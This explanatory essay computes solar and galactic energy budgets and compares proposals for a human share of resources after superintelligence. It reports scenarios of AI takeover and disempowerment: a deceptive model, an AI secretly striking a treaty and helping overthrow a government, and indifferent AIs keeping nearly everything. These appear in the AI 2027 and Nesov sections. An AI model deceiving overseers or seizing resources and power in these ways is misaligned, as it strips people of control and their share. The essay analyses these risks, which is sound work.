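# Measuring humanity's share of energy and matter under superintelligent expansion

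## What there is to divide: sunlight, matter and galaxies

Writers on AI safety use "superintelligence" to mean an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans at every kind of thinking and planning. Some of them expect such a system to spread its machinery through the solar system and then to other stars, and they ask what would remain for people. A few propose that humans keep a small part of the Sun's output, or of the galaxies within reach. Others doubt that an AI indifferent to people would leave them even that. The human share is whatever energy, matter or territory stays with humans, by agreement or by the AI's choice. Measuring it requires knowing how much there is within reach and how little of that Earth now receives.

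### The Sun and the planets

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 380 trillion trillion watts, a quantity astronomers call its luminosity. Earth catches very little of this, and two lengths are enough to work out how much. Earth has a radius r of 6,378 km and orbits at a distance d of about 149.6 million km. By the time sunlight has travelled that far it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πr². The fraction it catches is therefore

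πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.378 × 10^6 m / 2.992 × 10^11 m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying by the luminosity gives 1.7 × 10^17 watts (own calculation). Satellite measurements lead to the same answer by another route: about 1,361 watts reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, a figure called the irradiance, and Earth's disc covers 1.28 × 10^14 square metres.

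Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, puts world energy consumption in 2019 at 18.5 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Consumption on the ground can grow, but heat limits it, because nearly all the power a machine draws becomes waste heat that must leave the planet as infrared light. Fusion reactors that added 1% to the power Earth receives from the Sun, some ninety times human consumption in 2019, would warm the surface by roughly 1 °C (own calculation, from the rule that a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature). An industry that needed thousands of times more power would do better in space, where more sunlight is available and radiators can be made as large as needed to shed the heat.

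Matter, like light, is spread unevenly. The Sun has a mass of about 2.0 × 10^30 kg, some 333,000 times Earth's 5.97 × 10^24 kg. Mercury, the smallest planet, has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg, an eighteenth of Earth's. The giant planets far outweigh the rocky ones, but they consist mostly of hydrogen and helium, with little metal or rock. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so it holds a good part of the solar system's rock and metal that a superintelligence could access.

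### Dyson swarms

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and use nearly all of its light. He soon ruled out the solid shell that many readers pictured, calling it mechanically impossible. Part of the problem, Smith explains, is that a shell would drift relative to the star inside it and one comet could wreck it. The workable version is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors, each on its own orbit. A swarm survives the loss of some members. It also produces power as soon as the first collector is running, so its owner can use the early output to build the rest.

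Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) turned that feedback into a construction plan in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no aliens. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits, even if no one can build it today. Their plan takes its raw material from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer of 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick. That is ample for thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

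Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, and that automated factories need five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit. This small start is enough because the collectors multiply quickly (own calculation). One square kilometre at Mercury's distance receives about 9 billion watts, of which 0.3 billion goes into lifting material. Each kilogram needs about nine million joules to escape, so the panels lift 33 kg a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of that makes some 130 square kilometres of new collector a year. In five years the first square kilometre produces several hundred more, and each of those does the same, so a few rounds are enough to cover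 the whole sphere.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. From Earth, almost no change would be visible for about 25 years. The Sun would then dim rapidly, unless the builder left a gap for Earth's light.

The five-year manufacturing delay, not energy, sets this timetable. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and a finished swarm could supply that in about 40 hours, even with only a thirtieth of the sunlight going into the work (own calculation). Armstrong and Sandberg assume the five-year delay and do not derive it. They also list other difficulties, including the cooling of the planet's core as the digging goes deeper. Smith adds that most of Mercury's iron lies in that core and the crust is only about 1% iron, so the first collectors would need aluminium,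 magnesium or silicon. Smith prefers Mars, partly because spacecraft from Earth can enter orbit there far more easily, and sketches a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites that would match Earth's 2019 energy use within fifty years of the start of construction. That energy use is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Smith's plan still relies on rockets from Earth and human crews, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task, including building more machines.

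Denain and Ho (2026) focus mainly on whether, and how soon, a superintelligence would make that assumption true. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July 2026 in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, they discuss a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a population of superhuman AIs would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. They split such forecasts into two claims. They find the first, that automating AI research would quickly produce far better AIs, quite plausible. They regard the second, that enough brilliant AI workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years, as mostly unexamined, because it depends on how hard each technology is to develop, and few people have tried to estimate that.

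They propose choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what tools those AIs control, and then estimating the time or resources needed. They count Armstrong and Sandberg's paper among the closest existing work, though it makes no explicit assumptions about the number or speed of the AIs. The only public example they know of that does is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy rich in robot labour could double within weeks. The 31-year figure would be far too long if anything like that held on Mercury, and too short if some step in the chain were hard to automate. It is best read as evidence that physics allows a swarm within decades, and as weak evidence about when one would be built.

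### The reachable universe

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars besides the Sun, and there are other galaxies beyond it, but only some of them are within reach. Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, a galaxy that is distant enough recedes too fast for anything launched today to catch it. The boundary is the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in the deepest Hubble photographs are already beyond it. Telescopes still receive the light those galaxies gave off long ago, but no signal or probe sent now will ever reach them.

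The region inside the limit is the reachable universe, or, in a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, the affectable universe. Its radius, measured as distances stand today, comes from adding up the traveller's progress over all future time while allowing for the stretching of space:

R = ∫ v / a(t) dt

Here v is the traveller's speed and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, the sum stays finite even for a journey that never ends. For light it is about 16.6 billion light-years, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Slower travellers get much less far because they are still on their way when the expansion outpaces them. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that a craft needs about 1% of the speed of light, a hundred times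 the speed of chemical rockets, just to get past the relatively nearby Virgo cluster.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the limits for three launch speeds and counted the galaxies within each limit. The last row extends their count to the speed of light.

| Launch speed | Farthest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million |
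| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |
| Light speed (own calculation) | 16.6 | about 8 billion |

The final figure is roughly double the 4.13 billion above it, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius and (16.6 / 13.3)³ is about 1.9.

Other estimates put the number of reachable galaxies near 20 billion, and speed explains only part of the gap. The rest comes mainly from what counts as a galaxy, though researchers also use slightly different measured values for the universe's expansion, which shift the horizon a little. Armstrong and Sandberg started from an estimate of 170 billion galaxies in the observable universe, which goes back to *A Map of the Universe* and includes only galaxies brighter than a standard reference level. A reachable total of 20 billion requires about two and a half times as many galaxies in the same space, or more than 400 billion in the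 observable universe, which is reasonable if fainter galaxies count too. None of this changes how much matter there is. Faint galaxies add far more to the count than to the number of stars, so a promise of "one galaxy in a billion" could mean very different things depending on which galaxies the parties had in mind.

Reaching them would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending replicators, machines that land, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. In the most energy-intensive of their cases with a 30-gram replicator, launching fusion-braked probes at 80% of light speed towards every galaxy in range takes about six hours of the Sun's output, allowing for losses in the launcher and in the swarm that collects the energy. This figure depends heavily on the small payload. With a 500-tonne replicator, their upper bound, the same launch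 takes 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Even that is short compared with the journeys themselves, and a builder capable of making the swarm could also power the launch. Dust is another weak point they identify. If large particles between the galaxies were ten times more common than they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda.

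### Why an AI would want them

Energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. An AI built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one built to guard a city can guard it better with more machines. Agents with very different aims therefore end up wanting the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, relies on this idea when he argues that even the small fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth would have some value to a superintelligence.

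Armstrong and Sandberg add motives that apply even to an owner with no use for the resources. Spreading out protects against supernovas and wars. It also keeps territory from breakaway groups and alien civilisations, so an agent worried about rivals has reason to get there first. They imagine "police probes" sitting unobtrusively in every galaxy only to prevent unwelcome changes. Expansion takes few resources, so even a weak motive might be enough, and galaxies are steadily passing beyond the horizon, which is a reason not to delay.

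Their case concerns civilisations made up of many groups, where a single expansionist faction is enough to start expansion. It applies readily to a world of competing AIs. It is weaker for a single unified AI, which has no factions to escape or police, though fear of disasters and outside rivals would still give it a reason to expand. An AI with a goal that a fixed amount of resources could satisfy would have even less reason to take everything. Nothing in physics rules out such an AI, but few goals have an obvious point at which more energy stops being useful, even if only as insurance.

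### Plans for computing in orbit, 2026

Nobody has started building a Dyson swarm, but the idea has appeared in company filings. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as solar-powered data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". On the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type II civilisation uses the entire output of its star. Three days after the application, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX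 acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* describes a memo on the merger in which Musk foresaw adding 100 billion watts of AI computing a year in orbit, and eventually a trillion watts a year.

SpaceX was more guarded with investors. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that the company's pre-listing filing described the technology as unproven. Securities law requires such warnings, and they protect the company from lawsuits, so they are poor evidence that it expects to fail. Among SpaceX's rivals, Google intends to launch two test satellites by early 2027 and Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600, according to The Next Web.

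The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked the agency to waive its usual deployment deadlines, but Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that the licence requires SpaceX to deploy all million satellites by 2040. Each will be 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

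Musk gave a much larger figure in June 2026, saying that a millionth of the Sun's power could run AI far smarter than humanity, as Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'* (2026) reported. A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^20 watts, about 2,200 times all the sunlight that strikes Earth. SpaceX's first satellite design draws 150 kilowatts, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). A million of those would draw 150 billion watts, a little less than a millionth of the sunlight that strikes Earth. Even if launches from the ground added Musk's trillion watts every year, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 380 million years (own calculations). Getting there within a human lifetime would require industry in space that builds more of itself, as Armstrong and Sandberg's machines would on Mercury.

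## Proposals for leaving humans a share

The Sun and the reachable galaxies are so vast that a tiny fraction of them would make humanity far richer than it is now. Most proposals for a human share start from this fact, but they differ on who would give humans that share and whether wealth would be enough.

### One part in ten thousand

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines what people would owe to conscious software. It defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. A digital mind might do so because it needs fewer resources to run, or because it thinks thousands of times faster than a human brain. In the paper's example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life in digital form.

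A simple utilitarian would then give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out. Shulman and Bostrom think more ordinary principles would also be bad for humans. Because software can copy itself in moments, an equal basic income for every mind would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, and a vote for every mind would give digital minds control of taxes and property law.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare three policies: giving humans all resources, giving super-beneficiaries all of them, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because total wealth would be many orders of magnitude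 greater than today's. They would therefore accept a lower chance of either extreme in exchange for a higher chance of the split, partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

Shulman and Bostrom do not define "resources". If the term meant the Sun's output, 0.01% would be 3.8 × 10^22 watts, about 220,000 times the sunlight that strikes Earth. Each of eight billion people would get 4.8 trillion watts, about a quarter of the world's average power use in 2019 (own calculation).

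Whether so much would really be 90% as good as everything depends on how fast extra wealth stops mattering. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being, which makes value a logarithm. If the total is N times what humans use today, a ten-thousandth of it is then worth this fraction of the whole:

ln(N / 10,000) / ln(N) = 1 − 9.2 / ln(N)

For the Sun's output, N is about 2 × 10^13 and the answer is 70%. For the starlight of the 4 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg counted, N is about 2 × 10^34 and the answer is 88%, assuming each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way and each star is as bright as the Sun (own calculations). So the estimate is about right for someone with logarithmic tastes when the resources being divided are on the scale of the universe, and too low for someone whose wants can be fully satisfied. For someone who values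 every additional star as much as the last, 0.01% of the stars is worth 0.01% as much as all of them.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a good split is harder to keep than to describe. Humans would have to hold their portion indefinitely against machines that outnumber and outthink them. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and pass that wish on when they design their successors. This is morally difficult because the makers would be engineering the other party's consent. Many people who happily teach their children family loyalty would object to building it into the children's genes. Shulman and Bostrom still find some human privilege defensible as a practical compromise, and point out that societies already pay to protect white rhinos and the British royal family. But the plan would work only if the first generation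 of minds had the right motives and every later generation inherited them, and nobody yet knows how to ensure either.

### A comfortable sliver

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the AI forum LessWrong, predicts that if AI companies continue on their present course, AIs will probably let humanity survive and live well on a "tiny little bit" of some 4 billion reachable galaxies and keep the rest for good. In the discussion that followed, Nesov gave humans about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the galaxies, about a 20% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of a future that badly distorts what people want. That leaves roughly a 77% chance that humanity survives with only a tiny share.

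The argument begins with why people treat animals badly. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract value from them, and wild species die out mostly where saving them is expensive or hard to organise. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to exploit them. It could also save them easily, because it would have technology and skill in abundance and be short only of matter and computing power. Once it had set aside some matter for people, it could run their world as well as that matter allowed.

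All of this requires the AIs to care at least slightly about humans. Nesov compares the concern needed to that of most people, who would not let a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses die if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. AIs might acquire that much concern from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts at alignment, the effort to give AIs the values their makers intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that even less concern might be enough, so long as an AI would devote a trillionth of its resources to humans.

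One reader objected that the outcome is fragile, because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real say if the AIs valued them slightly more. But the range in between looks wide. Humans would survive and remain in the minority if an AI gave them anything from the sunlight Earth now receives to a tenth of the Sun's output, which is some 200 million times as much (own calculation). A much bigger threat to the prediction is the chance that the AIs would not care about humans at all.

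Humanity could survive on a small share of resources without keeping Earth. By "the future of humanity" Nesov means every mind that descends from today's civilisation, and in the distant future few of those might be biological or even human. An AI in a hurry to build on Earth could scan everyone and run the scans as software, or rebuild people later. In Nesov's most extreme scenario, a stingy AI doesn't scan anyone, lets everyone now alive die, and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity could also exist as computation spread across the AIs' machines rather than in its own region, with no direct access to the physical world so that it couldn't harm the AIs.

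Nesov does not think the sliver is a good outcome. A given amount of matter can support only so much thinking, so people with little matter could never grow into minds like those in charge. As the stars burn out in the very distant future, a small stock of matter and energy would also support fewer and shorter lives. This challenges the 90% estimate, because lifespan and growth may keep rising with resources long after comfort has levelled off.

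Nesov concludes that humanity should delay superintelligence, for a thousand years if necessary, and claim a much larger share. Nesov estimates that one galaxy becomes unreachable every few years, so a millennium of delay would lose only a few hundred out of 4 billion, or less than one in a million (own calculation). People alive today would lose more, since they might die before AI could extend their lives. The argument also assumes that a civilisation able to enforce such a long pause could avoid other self-inflicted disasters.

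### A treaty between two AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the positions, giving the unfriendly AI the smaller share. In the hopeful one of its two endings, the leading American company slows down, shuts off a deceptive model and builds a trustworthy successor called Safer-4. China's AI, DeepCent-2, doesn't care about China or people, and in July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 receives property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for "an extra few percent of resources". A shorter summary of *AI 2027* places DeepCent-2's share in the depths of space.

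On Armstrong and Sandberg's count, each percentage point of the reachable galaxies is about 41 million, so DeepCent-2 betrays China in exchange for something like a hundred million galaxies. Safer-4 gives up little that it values because the two AIs have different goals. Safer-4 cares a great deal about who lives on Earth and how, while DeepCent-2 wants room for endless research projects and regards the Chinese population as a nuisance. An AI negotiates this deal on humans' behalf, so it remains an open question whether humans could strike such bargains themselves.

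An oversight committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls Safer-4, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually hands power back to elected bodies or keeps it. The majority share that goes to humans could therefore end up belonging to the committee. Safer-4 itself imagines colonies populated by "Americans and their allies".

Since neither AI trusts the other, they jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only that AI, and inspectors confirm the replacement. Inspectors do not need to count every chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, breaking the treaty would require winning a civil war first. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe inspections of chips but no way of counting the stars each side later takes. They also call their alignment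 assumptions optimistic and present the ending as a forecast, not a plan to follow.

### Galaxies for everyone

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040 Plan A* in July 2026. In this plan, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and to hold off superintelligence until 2040. Once it arrives, they divide up space with its advice. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group moved the auction of galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because it worried about how policymakers in Washington would react.

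The epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A* gives people claims on space resources that they can sell. One reader estimated each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count of reachable galaxies, that is two fifths of a galaxy, or around 100 billion stars if the galaxies resemble the Milky Way. A ten-billionth of the Sun's output alone would be 3.8 × 10^16 watts, about 2,000 times the world's energy use in 2019 (own calculations).

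Letting people sell their galaxies has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the richest people of the 2030s would buy up everyone else's galaxies and their descendants would own them for ever. The precedent is Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had taken control. The reader who valued the tickets disagrees, expecting that all the money on Earth could buy out no more than a small minority.

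World wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent 1% of it on the tickets of 10% of humanity, they could pay about $6,000 a ticket (own calculation). Someone living on a few dollars a day would find that hard to refuse, but sellers under Plan A would not be poor. Alexander reports that the plan pays everyone a yearly dividend, which reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse, so the comparison probably overstates how many people would sell. It is still a fair warning, because those who did sell could never undo it.

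The contributor also argues that such inequality goes well beyond luxuries. People living as software would need computation to keep living, and computation requires usable energy, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than someone with one. Nesov's complaint about humans and AIs thus also applies among humans. Fear of being left behind could do harm sooner, because people who expect their wealth on the eve of superintelligence to fix their place forever have reason to grab what they can and resist safety measures that delay their gains. Under the epilogue's proposal, 10% of resources would be set aside for people who behaved altruistically, but the contributor doubts that this would change much, since people could fake altruism to qualify.

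*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* offers two remedies. One is to ban selling shares, borrowing against them and leasing them for very long periods, much as the law already bans selling one's organs. The other is to allot only the space within 1,000 light-years of Earth at first and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. The first allotment would include only about ten million of the Milky Way's stars (own calculation), leaving nearly all of the galaxy for later rounds. The plan's own supplement suggests a similar scheme, with 10% of resources distributed at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a thousand years. A commenter pointed out that people could copy themselves to claim more in later rounds. One proposed fix is to treat all copies of a person as one claimant, which requires someone to keep track of who is a copy of whom.

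Other readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* worried about what people would do with their galaxies. For example, religious or political zealots could ask obedient AIs to keep their communities faithful forever. The plan forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and its defenders think tolerance has worked better than fighting over beliefs. They expect few communities to stay dogmatic for thousands of years, but past communities did not have AIs to enforce their faith.

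### Whether the owners would stay owners

Some commentators on AI assume that property will carry over without a new system of tickets, so that people who hold shares in AI companies when superintelligence arrives can exchange them for moons and galaxies. If all of today's wealth were spent on 20 billion galaxies, each would cost about $25,000. With Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 4.13 billion, each would cost about $120,000 (own calculations).

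Critics doubt that any such title would last. Property depends on a government or some other power willing to enforce it, and a superintelligence would be stronger than any government. A group of AIs might well respect each other's property to avoid fighting, but that gives them no reason to include humans. *Dos Capital* warns that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns on it and could in time own nearly everything without breaking any law.

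The strength of these objections depends on the AI. They almost rule out an indifferent superintelligence honouring shareholdings. An AI that reliably followed human law might well preserve existing property rights, if only because nobody had time to agree on an alternative. But one that served everyone's interests would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist at the time. Proposals to allot galaxies therefore need both an AI obedient enough to uphold ownership and a reason for it to uphold that particular distribution. Plan A addresses the first requirement by delaying superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment.

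Distance makes enforcement harder still, since news of a theft in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops a remedy mentioned in the supplement to Plan A. Its *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard that stays stronger than anyone in the colony it travels with. The guard would stop settlers from seizing other people's territory, causing suffering on a vast scale or building anything that could destroy the universe, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

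Forethought acknowledges that bad rules might last forever and that a flaw common to all the guards would endanger every colony at once. The guards would also need to watch large factories everywhere. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that the guards enforced only a narrow set of rules. That guarantee is the weakest part of the plan, because it requires far more certainty about a superintelligence's behaviour than anyone can offer today.

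### How anyone would measure a share

None of these proposals includes a method for measuring the human share. Forethought's guards come closest, because each would audit how its colony uses computing power and other resources. But the guards would be checking for forbidden activities, and Forethought gives no procedure for totaling each party's holdings. Humans would also have to rely on the guards' own reports of what they found.

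Forethought's example shows why a human share is hard to measure from a distance. Someone on Earth agrees to run computers that produce pure pleasure, which a partner in Andromeda values, and in return the partner runs copies of that person. From far away the two kinds of computer would probably look the same, so a telescope might show that the machines exist but not whose interests they serve. A human share in Nesov's form, scattered through the AIs' own hardware, would be just as hard to pick out.

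Dividing by distance is easier because astronomers can locate a boundary 1,000 light-years away, though knowing where it is doesn't reveal what happens beyond it. Even a boundary can be unclear if the parties agree to it before working out how to measure it. In 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The treaty didn't specify which island to start from or how long a league was, and sailors of the time had no reliable way to find their longitude.

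| Proposal | Size of the human share | Base | Giver | Condition | Way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.01% | All resources, undefined | Whoever sets up the first institutions for digital minds | Digital minds keep upholding the arrangement | None |
| *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | A "tiny little bit" | About 4 billion reachable galaxies | The AIs in charge | The AIs care at least slightly about people | None |
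| *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | Most, held through a friendly AI | Resources in space | Two AIs, by secret treaty | The American AI is aligned and Consensus-1 enforces the treaty | None for resources; inspectors check chips |
| *AI 2040 Plan A*, epilogue | About a ten-billionth each, which owners may sell | Everything within reach | Governments advised by superintelligence | Alignment comes before superintelligence | None; guards on probes might enforce property |
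| *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* | A share for everyone that nobody may sell | Space resources, perhaps released by distance | Governments, then later civic processes | The ban on sales holds | Distance marks the shells; nothing measures their contents |

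## What a share means: an amount, a percentage or a place

Most proposals for a human share give a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, and some give no quantity at all. People who divide land, oil or water define shares in three ways. A fixed share, S = A, is an amount A that stays the same whatever the total. A proportional share, S = p × B, is a fraction p of some base B and changes with it. A partition gives each side a region and whatever that region holds.

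An amount, a percentage and a place can all describe the same share on the day an agreement is signed. Suppose an AI captures a millionth of the Sun's output, the figure Musk mentioned, while Earth gets its usual light. Humans then have 1.7 × 10^17 watts. That share can also be described as one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, 0.045% of what the AI captures, or whatever sunlight falls on Earth (own calculations). If conditions change, for example because the AI captures more, these descriptions no longer all give humans the same amount.

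If the AI's capture grows a millionfold, until it takes practically all the sunlight, a human share defined as a fixed amount stays at 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A share defined as a percentage of the Sun's output also stays the same, because the Sun has not changed. A share defined as a percentage of the AI's capture grows a millionfold too, to 1.7 × 10^23 watts, which humans would have to use far from Earth because that much power would melt the planet's surface. This last definition is also the only one that gives the AI a reason to understate its size, and the only one that humans could not check without counting the AI's machines.

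Under the partition, humans still own Earth but may lose its sunlight. That light crosses 150 million kilometres of someone else's territory to reach Earth, and owning the planet gives no right to light that a collector catches on the way. English law handles a small version of this problem with an easement, a right over a neighbour's land. The owner of a building whose windows have had daylight for twenty years can often stop a neighbour from blocking it. Any partition of the solar system would need a similar easement from the Sun to Earth that moves with Earth around its orbit.

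If the AI leaves for other stars and takes its collectors with it, the partition holds up best, because humans need nothing further from anyone. However, a treaty that assigned them only Earth would leave the ownership of the empty planets unsettled. A fixed amount is an obligation that the AI is no longer there to meet. That hardly matters while the Sun shines as before, but it matters a great deal if the AI had been lighting Earth with its own mirrors or lamps. A percentage of the AI's capture gives humans nothing if only capture in the solar system counts. If capture everywhere counts, the result is absurd, because the share grows with each new star the AI reaches but all the growth is light-years from the people who own it.

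### The choice of base

A percentage means very little to readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. This list compares some familiar quantities with fractions of the Sun's output, assuming eight billion people who each use about 100 watts of food energy (own calculations).

| Power | Watts | Part of the Sun's output | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human metabolism | 8 × 10^11 | 1 in 480 trillion | 100 W |
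| World energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 1 in 19 trillion | 2.5 kW |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1 in a trillion | 48 kW |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 22 MW |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1 in a million | 48 GW |

A trillionth of the Sun's output is about nineteen times the energy the world uses now, but energy statistics leave out the sunlight that people also depend on. Spread over Earth's disc in place of normal sunlight, a trillionth would provide 3 watts per square metre instead of 1,361. Noon would be about as bright as a lit room, and the temperature at which the planet radiates would fall from 255 kelvin to about 55, cold enough for the nitrogen in the air to freeze (own calculations). The same power could instead light crops inside sealed habitats. Crops turn roughly 1% of the light they receive into food, so growing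 the 100 watts of food a person needs takes about 10 kilowatts of light, and each person would have 48 kilowatts. A trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive in these habitats, but the forests and oceans outside would freeze.

The same fraction of two different totals can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The million satellites that SpaceX has permission to launch would draw about 150 billion watts, and a trillionth of that is 0.15 watts, enough for a small LED. A trillionth of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg counted is about 1/240 of a galaxy, which is a billion stars if the galaxies resemble the Milky Way and several hundred million if they are somewhat smaller. A billion stars produce about 36 orders of magnitude more power than the LED uses (own calculations).

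Christiano's trillionth of an AI's resources can also mean very different amounts. An AI would have to hold about 450 stars like the Sun before a trillionth of its power matched the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI confined to the solar system could therefore give humanity exactly that fraction and still let Earth freeze. If an AI had filled the Milky Way, it could leave Earth's sunlight alone and still owe humanity hundreds of millions of times as much power.

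### Flow and stock

Watts measure a flow, the rate at which energy arrives, while kilograms and joules measure a stock, the quantity someone holds. A clause that promises humans a fraction of "the Sun" could mean either.

Earth's fraction of the Sun's light, applied to the Sun's mass, gives

4.5 × 10^-10 × 2.0 × 10^30 kg ≈ 9 × 10^20 kg

or roughly the mass of Ceres, the dwarf planet that is the largest body in the asteroid belt. Earth itself is about 6,600 times heavier. So a rule under which humans kept "the fraction they have now" of everything in the solar system would preserve their sunlight exactly and entitle the other side to more than 99.9% of their planet (own calculations). Anyone drafting a proportional share has to choose separate fractions for light and for matter, or accept that result.

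In the long run, a stock of fuel can be worth more than a flow of sunlight. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about another five billion years. A mass of its gas equal to that of Ceres, fused into helium in reactors, would supply as much power as Earth now receives for some 70 billion years (own calculation, assuming 70% hydrogen and no reactor losses). *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes floating reactors that burn the helium and hydrogen of the giant planets, and a chain of lasers and relays that beams the energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. Harry estimates that the fuel would last 9.1 quadrillion years. A treaty that gave humans a perpetual right to sunlight and gave the AI Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune would therefore look fair for a few billion years and very unequal after that.

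A stock has its own drawbacks, because it runs out and is useless to people without the machines to exploit it. Humans today can use sunlight as it arrives, but they could do nothing with a mass of hydrogen equal to that of Ceres.

### Altering the Sun

All of this assumes the Sun's output is constant, but an advanced builder could change it. In star lifting, collectors near the Sun focus part of its light onto a small patch of its surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. The lost mass no longer presses on the core, so the Sun burns more slowly.

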